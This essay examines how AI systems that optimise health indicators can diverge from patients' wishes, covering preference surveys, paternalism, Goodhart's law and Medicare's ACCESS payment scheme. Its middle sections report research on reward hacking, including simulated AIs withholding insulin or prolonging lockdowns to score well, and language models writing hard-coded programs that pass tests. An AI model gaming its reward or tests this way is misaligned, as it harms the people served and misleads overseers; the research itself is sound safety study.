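Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, surveyed 226 people aged 60 or over who had a limited life expectancy because of cancer, heart failure or lung disease. They asked people whether they would accept a treatment if the alternative was death. Almost everyone (98.7%) said they would if it returned them to their current health with little time in hospital and few invasive procedures.

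Of these people, 11.2% would refuse the treatment if it were much more burdensome. Most would rather die than survive with severe functional impairment (74.4% would refuse treatment) or cognitive impairment (88.8%). They were also less willing to accept a risk of impairment than an equal risk of death.

An AI that minimised deaths would therefore treat most of these patients against their wishes. A QALY score can rate a condition as worse than death, but it applies the same weight to everyone, even though about a quarter of these patients would accept survival with severe functional impairment. Preferences did not differ by main diagnosis, so an AI could not have used diagnosis to predict which patients would accept it.

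### How much life people would trade for health

In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used a time trade-off to ask 414 patients how much of a year of life they would give up for excellent health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, so they would give up 2.3 months. Most would give up less than that, with 68.6% willing to trade at most one month. But 6% would give up far more, preferring two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

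Satisfaction with life does not explain most patients' reluctance to give up time. Only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, and these ratings accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much time people would trade (a correlation of 0.28).

Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients, if necessary, to predict the patients' answers. On average, these people overestimated how much time the patients would give up by only about 18 days a year, but a fifth of them overestimated it by three months or more. Age, diagnosis and other recorded facts also did little to predict the answers, so Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask the patients themselves.

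These patients seem much keener to stay alive than those in the survey by Fried and colleagues, but they were judging their own health rather than an imagined impairment. Tsevat thinks they were reluctant to trade time because they had adapted. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that he had earlier found that people with HIV or AIDS gave stable answers even as the disease progressed. Some people who say they would refuse life with an impairment might therefore come to value it. However, someone who dreads dementia may mainly want to avoid becoming a person who no longer recognises her children, and the prospect of being content in that condition doesn't address her concern.

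### Choosing the less happy option

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose what they expect to be best for their own wellbeing. They gave 2,699 Americans pairs of imaginary options, such as a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. People said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers matched 83% of the time, but the mismatches followed a pattern, as shown by these results from Cornell University students, which exclude those who expected to be equally happy either way.

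| Option A | Option B | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep | Higher pay | 23% | 1% |
| A sociable college | A selective college | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion | A practical career | 35% | 3% |

If the mismatches came only from carelessness, they would probably be as balanced for careers as they are for fruit. To find out what else the students cared about, the researchers asked them to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, accounting for 38% of the variation. Adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%, with sense of purpose contributing most, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. The 11 aspects mattered more in the choice between a passion and a practical career, where they raised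 the figure from 24% to 37%.

Expected health did not help predict people's choices overall once the researchers accounted for happiness, though it did matter in a choice between going out and sleeping. None of the options involved serious illness, so this result isn't evidence that people are indifferent to health.

The 83% match may also be too high. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, note that people may assume that getting what they want will make them happy. They credit an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that people would probably also predict that they will smile more in the life they prefer, but that doesn't make smiling their goal.

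Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the people making them, so *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2014) studied a real one. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a computer matches them to places in a way that gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. Soon after 561 students had submitted their rankings, the researchers asked how each of their top four programmes would affect their wellbeing. The students' rankings depended more on a programme's prestige and on what suited their partner, and less on their social life, than their expected wellbeing did. Fewer than 1% thought they had made a mistake in their ranking.

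When students expected two programmes to differ in life satisfaction, that difference predicted their preference 77% of the time. Differences in expected stress predicted it only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. An AI that steered students towards the least stressful programmes, perhaps by using data from their watches, would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

Even a measure that usually predicts choices can weigh goods wrongly. Suppose a student cares twice as much about prestige as about her social life, but her happiness depends twice as much on her social life:

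preference = 2 × prestige + social life

happiness = prestige + 2 × social life

If one programme is better in both respects, it scores higher on both formulas. But if the first programme scores 8 for prestige and 4 for social life, and the second scores 5 and 8, she prefers the first (20 to 18) although she would be happier at the second (21 to 16). The formulas can rank the programmes differently only when she has to give up some of one good to get more of the other, which is also when she is most likely to want advice.

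### Happiness against health

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos avoided the problem with predictions by stating how happy each life would be. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of lives, such as a satisfied life without enough money to get by and an unsatisfied life with enough. Most chose the happier life over more income, education, career success or a better family life, but not over better health. In Britain, only 29% to 43% chose happiness over health, depending on whether the question described happiness as a feeling, as satisfaction or as a sense that life is worthwhile.

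These results don't establish a general preference for health. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) later surveyed about 4,000 people and specified that both lives would be equally long. About half chose happiness (50.4% in Britain and 53.7% in the United States). In the earlier survey, people may have assumed that poor health would also shorten their lives.

The answers depended heavily on the chooser's health and age. People in poor physical health were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose the happy life for themselves than people in excellent health, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. People over 60 were about 24 points less likely to do so than people under 30. An AI therefore could not assume that a single trade-off between health and happiness, taken from such a survey, would suit everyone it serves.

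### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people care about more than how their lives feel. He imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. While connected, you would believe you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life. He suggests that we want to do certain things and not only experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with reality.

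If he is right, an AI should not aim only at good feelings. Adding a bodily target would not help, because the machine could also keep the person's blood pressure, weight and sleep in perfect order. She would be healthy and report being happy, but she would have no real friends and would have written nothing.

One reply is that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would like to leave. When they knew nothing about their life outside, about half chose to stay. If contact with reality were all that mattered, nearly all should have left.

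The result weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it. If only experiences mattered, hardly anyone should have left a pleasant life for an unknown one, yet about half did. Attachment to one's present life also isn't necessarily a bias. A father may refuse to plug in because he loves his actual children, and an exact imitation of their company would not give him what he wants.

### When choices are mistakes

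Choices can also be poor evidence of what is good for someone. People mispredict their feelings, as healthy people did when they imagined life on dialysis. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues interpret some choices against expected happiness as errors, because people give too much weight to money and other things they can count and too little to how they will feel. The students in the 2012 study gave this view limited support. Only 7% called a mismatch between their choice and their expected happiness a mistake, but 23% thought they would regret one.

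People may also lack self-control. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people which option they would want themselves to choose, in 28% of cases the answer differed from the option they predicted they would choose. Addiction is the clearest example of poor self-control. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) found that higher cigarette taxes made people who were likely to smoke happier, which is hard to explain if smoking was simply what they wanted. However, when Benjamin and colleagues left out the cases where self-control might be a problem, purpose, family and the other goods still helped to explain the students' choices.

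The act of choosing can also change what someone picks. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who would like to receive all of a sum of money but splits it equally when the decision is hers, because she feels responsible for it. A planner who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that she also wants an equal split when someone else decides. Similarly, a patient might ask for another round of chemotherapy because refusing feels like abandoning her family, yet be relieved if her doctor advised against it.

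### Informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defended the informed-preference view, which holds that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. A person's informed choice may differ from her actual one because the facts replace her beliefs, but both choices depend on her own values. An AI that maximised a health score would replace her values too, because it would rank her options by that score.

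Suppose the retired teacher refuses her third blood pressure drug because she thinks it will damage her kidneys. If she is mistaken, her assistant should tell her. She might still refuse because taking the drug would mean losing her afternoon walk. In that case she is weighing the walk against the risk of a stroke, and no further fact about her blood pressure would show that she is wrong.

In the 2021 survey, Adler and colleagues told a random half of the respondents that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This information raised the share of Americans who preferred for themselves a satisfied life in poor health from 47.1% to 55.9%, but made no significant difference to what British respondents chose for themselves. Some of the preference for health therefore seems to rest on a mistaken view of illness, though respondents may also have guessed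 from the message which answer the researchers wanted.

But two paragraphs of text can't convey what it is like to be ill, and even people who have lived with the same condition may disagree about how bad it is. Former colostomy patients would have given up more of their lives to avoid a colostomy than current patients would. Living with a condition can change what people value as well as what they know, so anyone who holds the informed-preference view has to decide which set of values counts. An AI that makes this decision for someone is doing more than correcting her beliefs.

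### Correcting people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. It is easier to justify when they don't know the facts than when they do. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and he understands it, Mill thinks you should warn him and then let him decide.

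An AI with a health target would struggle to distinguish these cases. If it assumes that well-informed people put health first, it will interpret any other choice as evidence of ignorance or weakness, and nothing a patient says could show otherwise. It needs evidence of a mistake besides the choice itself, such as an identifiable false belief or the patient's statement that she wants to stop. There is such evidence in Miller's example of a girl with anorexia, who is wrong about her weight and the danger she is in, but not in the case of a patient who understands her prognosis and refuses a ventilator.

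Correcting beliefs can also be a way of controlling people. A truthful assistant could mention every stroke the teacher's drug might prevent and never mention her walks. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI meant to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if it has hidden assumptions about what is good and pushes users towards them. A doctor with such assumptions affects the patients in one practice, but a widely used assistant could push millions of people in the same direction.

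*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to record how patients, the public and professionals make clinical decisions, starting with triage, where medicine already uses AI. These records could reveal when an AI's priorities differ from those of the people it serves. But the very old patients differed so much in what they would trade that even an accurate average would be wrong for many of them.

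Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. For example, a smoker could tell her assistant not to order cigarettes. If she asked for some that evening and it refused, it would be enforcing her decision rather than its own. She might change her mind for good reasons, so she needs a way to cancel the instruction. A one-day delay before the cancellation took effect would protect her from a passing craving and still leave the decision with her.

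## What happens when an AI optimises an imperfect indicator

A smoker who asks an AI assistant to help her quit has chosen its goal, but the assistant still needs a way to measure her progress. It might use the carbon monoxide in her breath, which rises when she smokes and falls again within hours. If its designers reward it for low readings, it can earn that reward by helping her stop, or by telling her to take the test each morning before her first cigarette, when the level has fallen overnight.

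This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about British monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down once officials used them to control the economy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2019) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised.

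| Form | How the proxy fails | Health example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy partly reflects chance or irrelevant factors, so the best scores are partly luck | The patient with the lowest blood pressure at one visit usually has a higher reading at the next |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes outside the usual range | Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, but lowering it too far makes people faint |
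| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, because the proxy isn't what causes it | Niacin raises HDL cholesterol but doesn't seem to help patients who already take a statin |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | A clinic that earns a bonus for low readings takes three and records the lowest |

With regressional failure alone, the patient can still expect to benefit, but by less than the proxy score indicates. Suppose an AI chooses between treatment plans whose proxy scores and true benefits are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. A plan that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy will, on average, be only one standard deviation above average in benefit. Extremal, causal and adversarial failures are more serious, because the patient may gain nothing or end up worse off.

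### Doing worse than ordinary practice

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how bad a result must be to count as a failure, or which measures are reasonable proxies. If designers rewarded an AI for raising people's blood pressure and it harmed them as a result, the fault would lie in the designers' absurd choice of target. An earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was the true goal in different units, which almost no health indicator could be.

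Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, the ordinary behaviour under which someone saw the proxy track the goal. For an assistant that manages blood pressure, the base policy could be the usual practice of doctors. Let *R* be the true reward for taking an action in a situation, and let *R̃* be the proxy reward. *R̃* is a correlated proxy if

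corr(*R̃*, *R*) = *r* > 0

across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, trained on the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*),

where *J* is the average reward that a policy earns over time, with later rewards counting slightly less.

This definition fits the way people choose health indicators. Doctors trust blood pressure because it has tracked strokes in the patients they treat, and the definition requires only this kind of correlation. The proxy may still diverge completely from the goal in situations that never arise in ordinary practice.

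The definition also sets a low standard. Where doctors treat high blood pressure badly, an AI could manipulate half of its readings and still leave patients slightly better off than before. This would not be reward hacking under the definition, although the patients would have good reason to complain.

### How much a correlation can guarantee

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a lower bound on how well an AI does when all we know is the correlation. It measures both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. If the AI improves on the base policy's proxy score by *p*, then

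gain on the true goal ≥ *r* · *p* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *p*²).

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the AI departs from ordinary behaviour. If the base policy spends a share *b* of its time in some situation and the AI spends a share *a* there, then

χ² = Σ (*a* − *b*)² / *b*,

where the sum covers every combination of situation and action. Dividing by *b* makes it costly to do things that used to be rare. Suppose doctors keep patients below a systolic pressure of 110 for 10% of the time, and the AI raises this to 20%. Counting only whether pressure is above or below 110, χ² is 0.11. If the doctors' share was 1% and the AI raises it to 50%, χ² is about 24. If doctors never did it at all, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

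The formula comes from splitting the true goal into two parts:

true goal = *r* × proxy + √(1 − *r*²) × rest.

Here "rest" is everything the proxy misses, such as dizziness, and it is uncorrelated with the proxy in ordinary data. A gain of *p* on the proxy contributes *r* · *p* to the goal, so the patient gains less than the score suggests, which is regressional failure. The rest may also change by *q*. The AI's total departure from ordinary behaviour limits the size of *q*, because *p*² + *q*² ≤ χ². In the worst case *q* = −√(χ² − *p*²), and substituting this gives the bound.

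Take a strong correlation of *r* = 0.8 and an AI that raises its proxy score by one standard deviation, so *p* = 1. If it does this by staying close to ordinary practice, with χ² = 1.5, the bound is

0.8 − 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ +0.38.

If it reaches the same score with more unusual behaviour, so that χ² = 4, the bound is

0.8 − 0.6 × √3 ≈ −0.24.

Patients must gain at least 0.38 standard deviations in the first case but could lose 0.24 in the second. A gain is no longer guaranteed once χ² exceeds *p*²/(1 − *r*²), which is about 2.8 here. Someone who saw only the proxy score could not tell the two cases apart.

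A negative bound means only that patients could be worse off, given the correlation. Liu and colleagues obtained the bound by finding the true goal, among all those with the given correlation, for which the AI's behaviour would turn out worst. At χ² = 4, some possible goal would therefore leave patients exactly 0.24 standard deviations worse off, so nobody could prove a better guarantee from the correlation alone. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly weaker bound, which gives 0.33 instead of 0.38 in the first case.

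Most correlations between health indicators and wellbeing are much lower than 0.8. Ngamaba and colleagues found an average of about 0.35 between health and subjective wellbeing. That figure comes from comparing people with one another, not the situations an AI might create, so it is only an illustration. With *r* = 0.35, the behaviour that guaranteed a gain of 0.38 could instead cause a loss of 0.31. The guarantee fails once χ² exceeds 1.14, and χ² must be at least 1 if *p* = 1. An AI that improved people's health to make them happier could therefore depart very little from ordinary practice before the guarantee failed.

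### A pandemic and a patient with diabetes

In a simulation, researchers can define the true reward and measure how it changes while an AI optimises something else. Laidlaw and colleagues used two health simulations that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had adapted to study reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022).

In the first, an AI sets restrictions during a Covid-19 outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The restrictions have five levels. Each day the AI receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. The base policy imitates strategies that governments used and some that researchers wrote by hand.

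The proxy rewards low infections, light restrictions (for the sake of the economy) and gradual changes, but omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and light restrictions a weight of only 0.1.

The second simulation models a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. Every five minutes, the AI receives the patient's recent blood sugar levels and decides how much insulin to give. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. The proxy rewards low treatment costs, and the true reward is a standard index of health risk based on blood sugar.

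The table shows each policy's median true reward over five training runs. Figures closer to zero are better, and the two columns use different units.

| Policy | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without limits | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | −10.24 | −47.6 |
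| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In both simulations, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it freely led to a far worse result than ordinary behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that in the pandemic simulation, the AI kept strict lockdowns in place even when infections were low. The failure came from what the designers had left out of the proxy, since a health department would reasonably want to track everything in it.

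In the diabetes simulation, the AI saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health, and the risk index became eight times worse. Here money is the proxy, and the health index is assumed to measure health correctly. The result is a good reason not to let an AI minimise the cost of care, but it doesn't show whether the index itself would be a safe target. Testing that would require an independent measure of how the patient fares, such as survival or the patient's own account. Such a test would be worth doing because, in the ACCORD trial, lower blood sugar came with more deaths.

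Pan and colleagues had run the same simulation with the roles reversed, using a health-risk index as the proxy and low cost as the true reward, on behalf of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger AI systems reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, so Pan and colleagues classed this as a failure. Spending more to protect health is a success in one study and a failure in the other because the researchers chose different goals. A real patient would probably care about both health and cost.

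### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the AI for departing from the base policy. Researchers call this regularisation. Laidlaw and colleagues train the AI to maximise

proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty. In the diabetes simulation, the best version of this approach achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic it achieved only 21%, but it still did better than the base policy.

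The effect of the penalty depends on whether it applies to unusual actions or unusual situations. When companies train chatbots on human preferences, they commonly penalise responses that the original model would have been unlikely to give, which is a penalty on actions. This works for single responses. In the two health simulations, a penalty on actions prevented the disastrous results of training without limits, but the AI did only about as well as the base policy. If an AI gives slightly less insulin than usual every five minutes, no single dose is strange, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual situations accounts for this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

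Even the better penalty is hard to set. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths of one version in the diabetes simulation, and four of them, including the strongest, left the patient worse off than the base policy did. The table shows the best results, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could do this in practice, because an AI needs a proxy only when the true reward is unknown. The correlation and χ² also have to be estimated. Liu and colleagues found that the original method estimated χ² poorly and that the resulting AI still entered some situations that the base policy rarely or never produced.

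Regularisation also keeps the AI from finding anything very new. An AI that had to stay close to medical practice in 1990 would not have discovered the drug combinations that later brought HIV under control. A regularised AI would also tend to repeat doctors' mistakes, such as undertreating pain when they doubt the patient. These drawbacks are acceptable for an assistant that adjusts treatment with established drugs, but they would defeat the purpose of an AI meant to find better treatments.

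Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to correct the proxy instead. Their method trains an AI on the proxy, then has evaluators choose between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. It uses these preferences to learn a correction that lowers the reward mainly where the proxy was too high, and repeats the process. The corrected rewards produced better policies than the reference policy in all four simulations, including both health ones.

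However, the preferences in these experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, not from people. Human evaluators would have to compare long records of insulin doses or lockdowns and notice what had gone wrong. The method also needs examples of the AI behaving badly, which are safe to collect in a simulator but not in a hospital.

### What happens as systems become more capable

Pan and colleagues tested how an AI's capability affects reward hacking, using nine faulty proxies in four simulations: the two health simulations, a traffic simulation and a video game. They mainly varied the size of the AI's neural networks, by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In some simulations, they also varied training time, the precision of the AI's actions and the quality of its information.

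With five of the nine proxies, more capable systems scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because that kept the average speed of all the cars high. In the pandemic simulation, wider testing gave the AI better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

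How often the true reward fell depended on the type of fault in the proxy. It fell in only one of four cases when the proxy included the right things with the wrong weights. For example, giving too little weight to health in the pandemic did no lasting damage. It fell in four of five cases when the proxy replaced or omitted something important, or covered only part of the system. There are few cases, but they suggest that designers of a health target should worry less about exact weights than about what the target leaves out.

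In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even in the behaviour of the fully trained system, so poor correlation doesn't explain these failures. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking by comparing each system's actions with those of a trusted one. On the pandemic task, three such detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector that scored 88% was barely better than guessing on one of the traffic tasks.

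Later work on these simulations has mostly tested remedies, but it offers some evidence about the effects of stronger optimisation. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained AI systems for longer on their corrected rewards, the results stayed the same or improved in the pandemic and traffic simulations but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model to score highly on a small AI system that predicts human preferences, and used a larger, more reliable predictor as the true reward. The language model's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train it on the larger predictor as a comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that one too. Liu and colleagues mention that language models have similarly written trivial or hard-coded programs that pass the tests without solving the general problem.

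### What a simulation can establish

These experiments show that reward hacking can happen with plausible health targets, but not how often it would happen. Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be faulty, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when nothing prevented it. The networks were also tiny by current standards and contained no medical knowledge. A current language model contains the information that withholding insulin can kill, and it might refuse to withhold it even if doing so raised its score. How far designers can rely on that refusal depends on whether training on the score weakens it.

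The true reward in a simulation is also only a formula. In the pandemic experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because the public would resent rules imposed before an outbreak was visible. An epidemiologist might well prefer the larger networks' policy.

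Simulated people also don't react as real ones do. The simulated patient can't complain or switch off the pump, which makes the simulation harsher than a clinic. But nobody in it falsifies a test or games a target, so it almost entirely omits adversarial failure.

The argument about correlation doesn't depend on how realistic any simulation is. Suppose an assistant learns from the records of a million patients whose doctors hardly ever lowered systolic pressure below 110. Ten million more records from the same doctors would give a more precise value for *r*, but almost no evidence about what happens at 95. Two theories of what is good for patients could fit all these records and have entirely different implications for a pressure of 95. The surrogate paradox shows that this can happen even when the biomarker affects survival.

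The records can therefore support small adjustments within the range that doctors already use. Going further requires testing the new treatment on a limited number of people and measuring how they fare as well as their readings. If the test goes well and doctors adopt the treatment, their practice becomes a new base policy. The correlation then has to be measured again, and it may be weaker than before.

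## Health-care AI and payment schemes that already use indicators as targets

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began a ten-year experiment in which it pays organisations for improving patients' readings and symptom scores. The scheme, ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. Medicare usually pays for each visit or test, but ACCESS offers organisations a fixed sum per patient, paid in full only if enough of their patients reach set targets. Sutton and Shiff (2025), officials at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, argue in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that paying this way frees clinicians to adopt any technology that measurably improves health.

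### What ACCESS counts as success

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gave a 10-point fall in systolic blood pressure as an example of a target. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027, sets stricter final targets. A patient's systolic pressure must fall by at least 15 points or end below 130.

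| Patients | What a patient must achieve | Maximum payment in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions | Targets for blood pressure and weight, plus HbA1c for people with prediabetes and LDL cholesterol for people with abnormal blood fats | $360 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or diseased arteries | Similar targets, with different limits for HbA1c and cholesterol | $420 |
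| Chronic pain | Better function on a questionnaire, with pain no more than 2 points worse out of 10 | $180 |
| Depression or anxiety | Depression score down 5 points out of 27 and anxiety score down 4 out of 21; a score that starts below 10 only has to stay there | $180 |

A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them. A patient with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four targets has a 41% chance of meeting them all. For kidney function, CMS set no target because experts don't agree on one, so organisations only have to submit test results.

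In the retired teacher's case, the scheme would work well in the first year and badly in the second. If she joined with a pressure of 155, the two drugs that brought it down to 135 would meet the blood pressure target, and the organisation would gain nothing by adding the third. In the second year she would start at 135 and have to get below 130, which the third drug would achieve. Her dizziness and her lost walk would not affect the payment, because the payment measures for heart patients include no questionnaire. CMS may later add a measure of fitness or physical activity, which could detect the lost walk.

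The organisation also has a financial reason to prefer a prescription, even when coaching the teacher on her diet would suit her better. Medicare covers medicines separately, while the organisation would have to fund an hour of coaching from its fixed payment.

### Where the money directs effort

An organisation earns full payment if at least half of its patients succeed. Below that, if *s* is the share who succeed,

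payment = full payment × *s*/0.5,

but CMS never cuts the payment by more than half for missed targets. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 patients in the first track. Medicare pays 80% of the $360, or $288 per patient, and patients owe the rest unless the organisation waives it. Raising the number of successes from 400 to 401 adds $576, twice what Medicare pays for one patient. Raising it from 500 to 501 adds nothing, and neither does raising it from 200 to 201.

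An AI that maximised this revenue would work on the patients closest to their targets until half had succeeded, and then stop. Other rules discourage this. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and can expel organisations that perform poorly. It also measures improvement from each patient's starting point, which reduces the incentive to turn away people whose readings are far from normal.

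The application guide required organisations to report final results at the end of the year, even for patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure improvements lasted. The current rules let organisations report success up to 90 days early for heart patients and 180 days early for patients with pain, depression or anxiety. If a patient's depression returns after the early report, the success still counts, although CMS will use the later scores for monitoring.

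### Why some targets use patients' own reports

No blood test or scan measures how much pain someone feels or how depressed they are, so ACCESS relies on patient-reported outcomes for these conditions. CMS chose its measures partly because they are valid, can detect change and are easy to collect, and standard questionnaires meet these criteria reasonably well. The pain track requires patients to function better as well as feel less pain, so an organisation can't earn the payment with a drug that reduces pain but leaves the patient in bed.

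Patients in these two tracks also answer one question about how much better or worse they are since treatment began. The answer doesn't affect payment, but CMS will use it to check whether the required changes in the other scores matter to patients. This is a good safeguard that the heart tracks lack. The application guide had required a questionnaire on general functioning for depression and anxiety, but the questionnaire is now optional.

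Questionnaires also have weaknesses as targets. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve without it. Robert Trestman, a psychiatrist whose committee advised on the mental health measures, makes this point in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (Rebernik, 2026). Because CMS compares each patient's final score with their first, it will pay for some recoveries that the organisation did not cause.

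CMS can estimate how often this happens because it randomly assigns about a tenth of eligible applicants to a control group that gets only ordinary care under Medicare for a year. Comparing the groups will show whether ACCESS as a whole helps the kind of people who volunteer for it. Trestman doubts the comparison will provide enough data to judge any one of the many technologies involved.

### The companies and the role of AI

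Sources put the number of participating organisations at 160 (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*) or more than 180 (American Action Forum, *Medicare's ACCESS Model Goes Live*). According to Rebernik, they include WHOOP, which makes wearable sensors; the coaching app Lark; and companies such as WellDoc that combine clinicians with AI.

ACCESS doesn't require AI, but its low fixed payments give organisations a reason to use anything that saves staff time. CMS gives the example of AI-guided exercise therapy supervised by a physical therapist, and it allows software to deliver treatment directly if a clinician oversees it. Every organisation must appoint a doctor responsible for patients' care. CMS watches for overtreatment and can audit organisations or remove them. It accepts patients' own reports of their weight and symptoms but not of their blood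 pressure, which makes blood pressure readings harder to falsify.

Some of the technology is unproven. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot in which the FDA allows certain digital devices that it has not yet authorised, if patients give special consent and the manufacturer collects safety and performance data. Trestman objects that ACCESS "skips over the validation stage" and turns patients into testers, usually without their realising it. The American Academy of Family Physicians cautiously supported the scheme but wanted to know how CMS would ensure that the devices are safe and effective (AAFP, *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model*, 2025).

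There are no results yet. Even a patient with depression who joined on the first day could not count as a success before January 2027. At a CMS event in September, an official said nurses had restarted medication for a woman in her seventies after a routine wellness check revealed a blood pressure problem, but one case can't show whether patients do better on average.

CMS is expanding its ACCESS scheme. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) lists a chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco among the additions. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that CMS now proposes to pay for AI by results in prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. Payerchin reports that private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments.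 If the targets are badly chosen, the mistake will affect far more people than the original experiment did.

### The penalty for hospital readmissions

An older Medicare scheme, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, has run long enough for researchers to study its effects. Since October 2012, it has cut payments to hospitals when too many of their patients return within 30 days of going home. It first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia, and the largest penalty is now 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Some readmissions happen because a hospital sent a patient home too early or arranged poor follow-up care, so a fall in readmissions can reflect better treatment. It can also reflect more deaths at home, because a patient who dies there counts as not readmitted.

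Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for risk, the share readmitted within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the scheme to 18.4% once penalties began, but the share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

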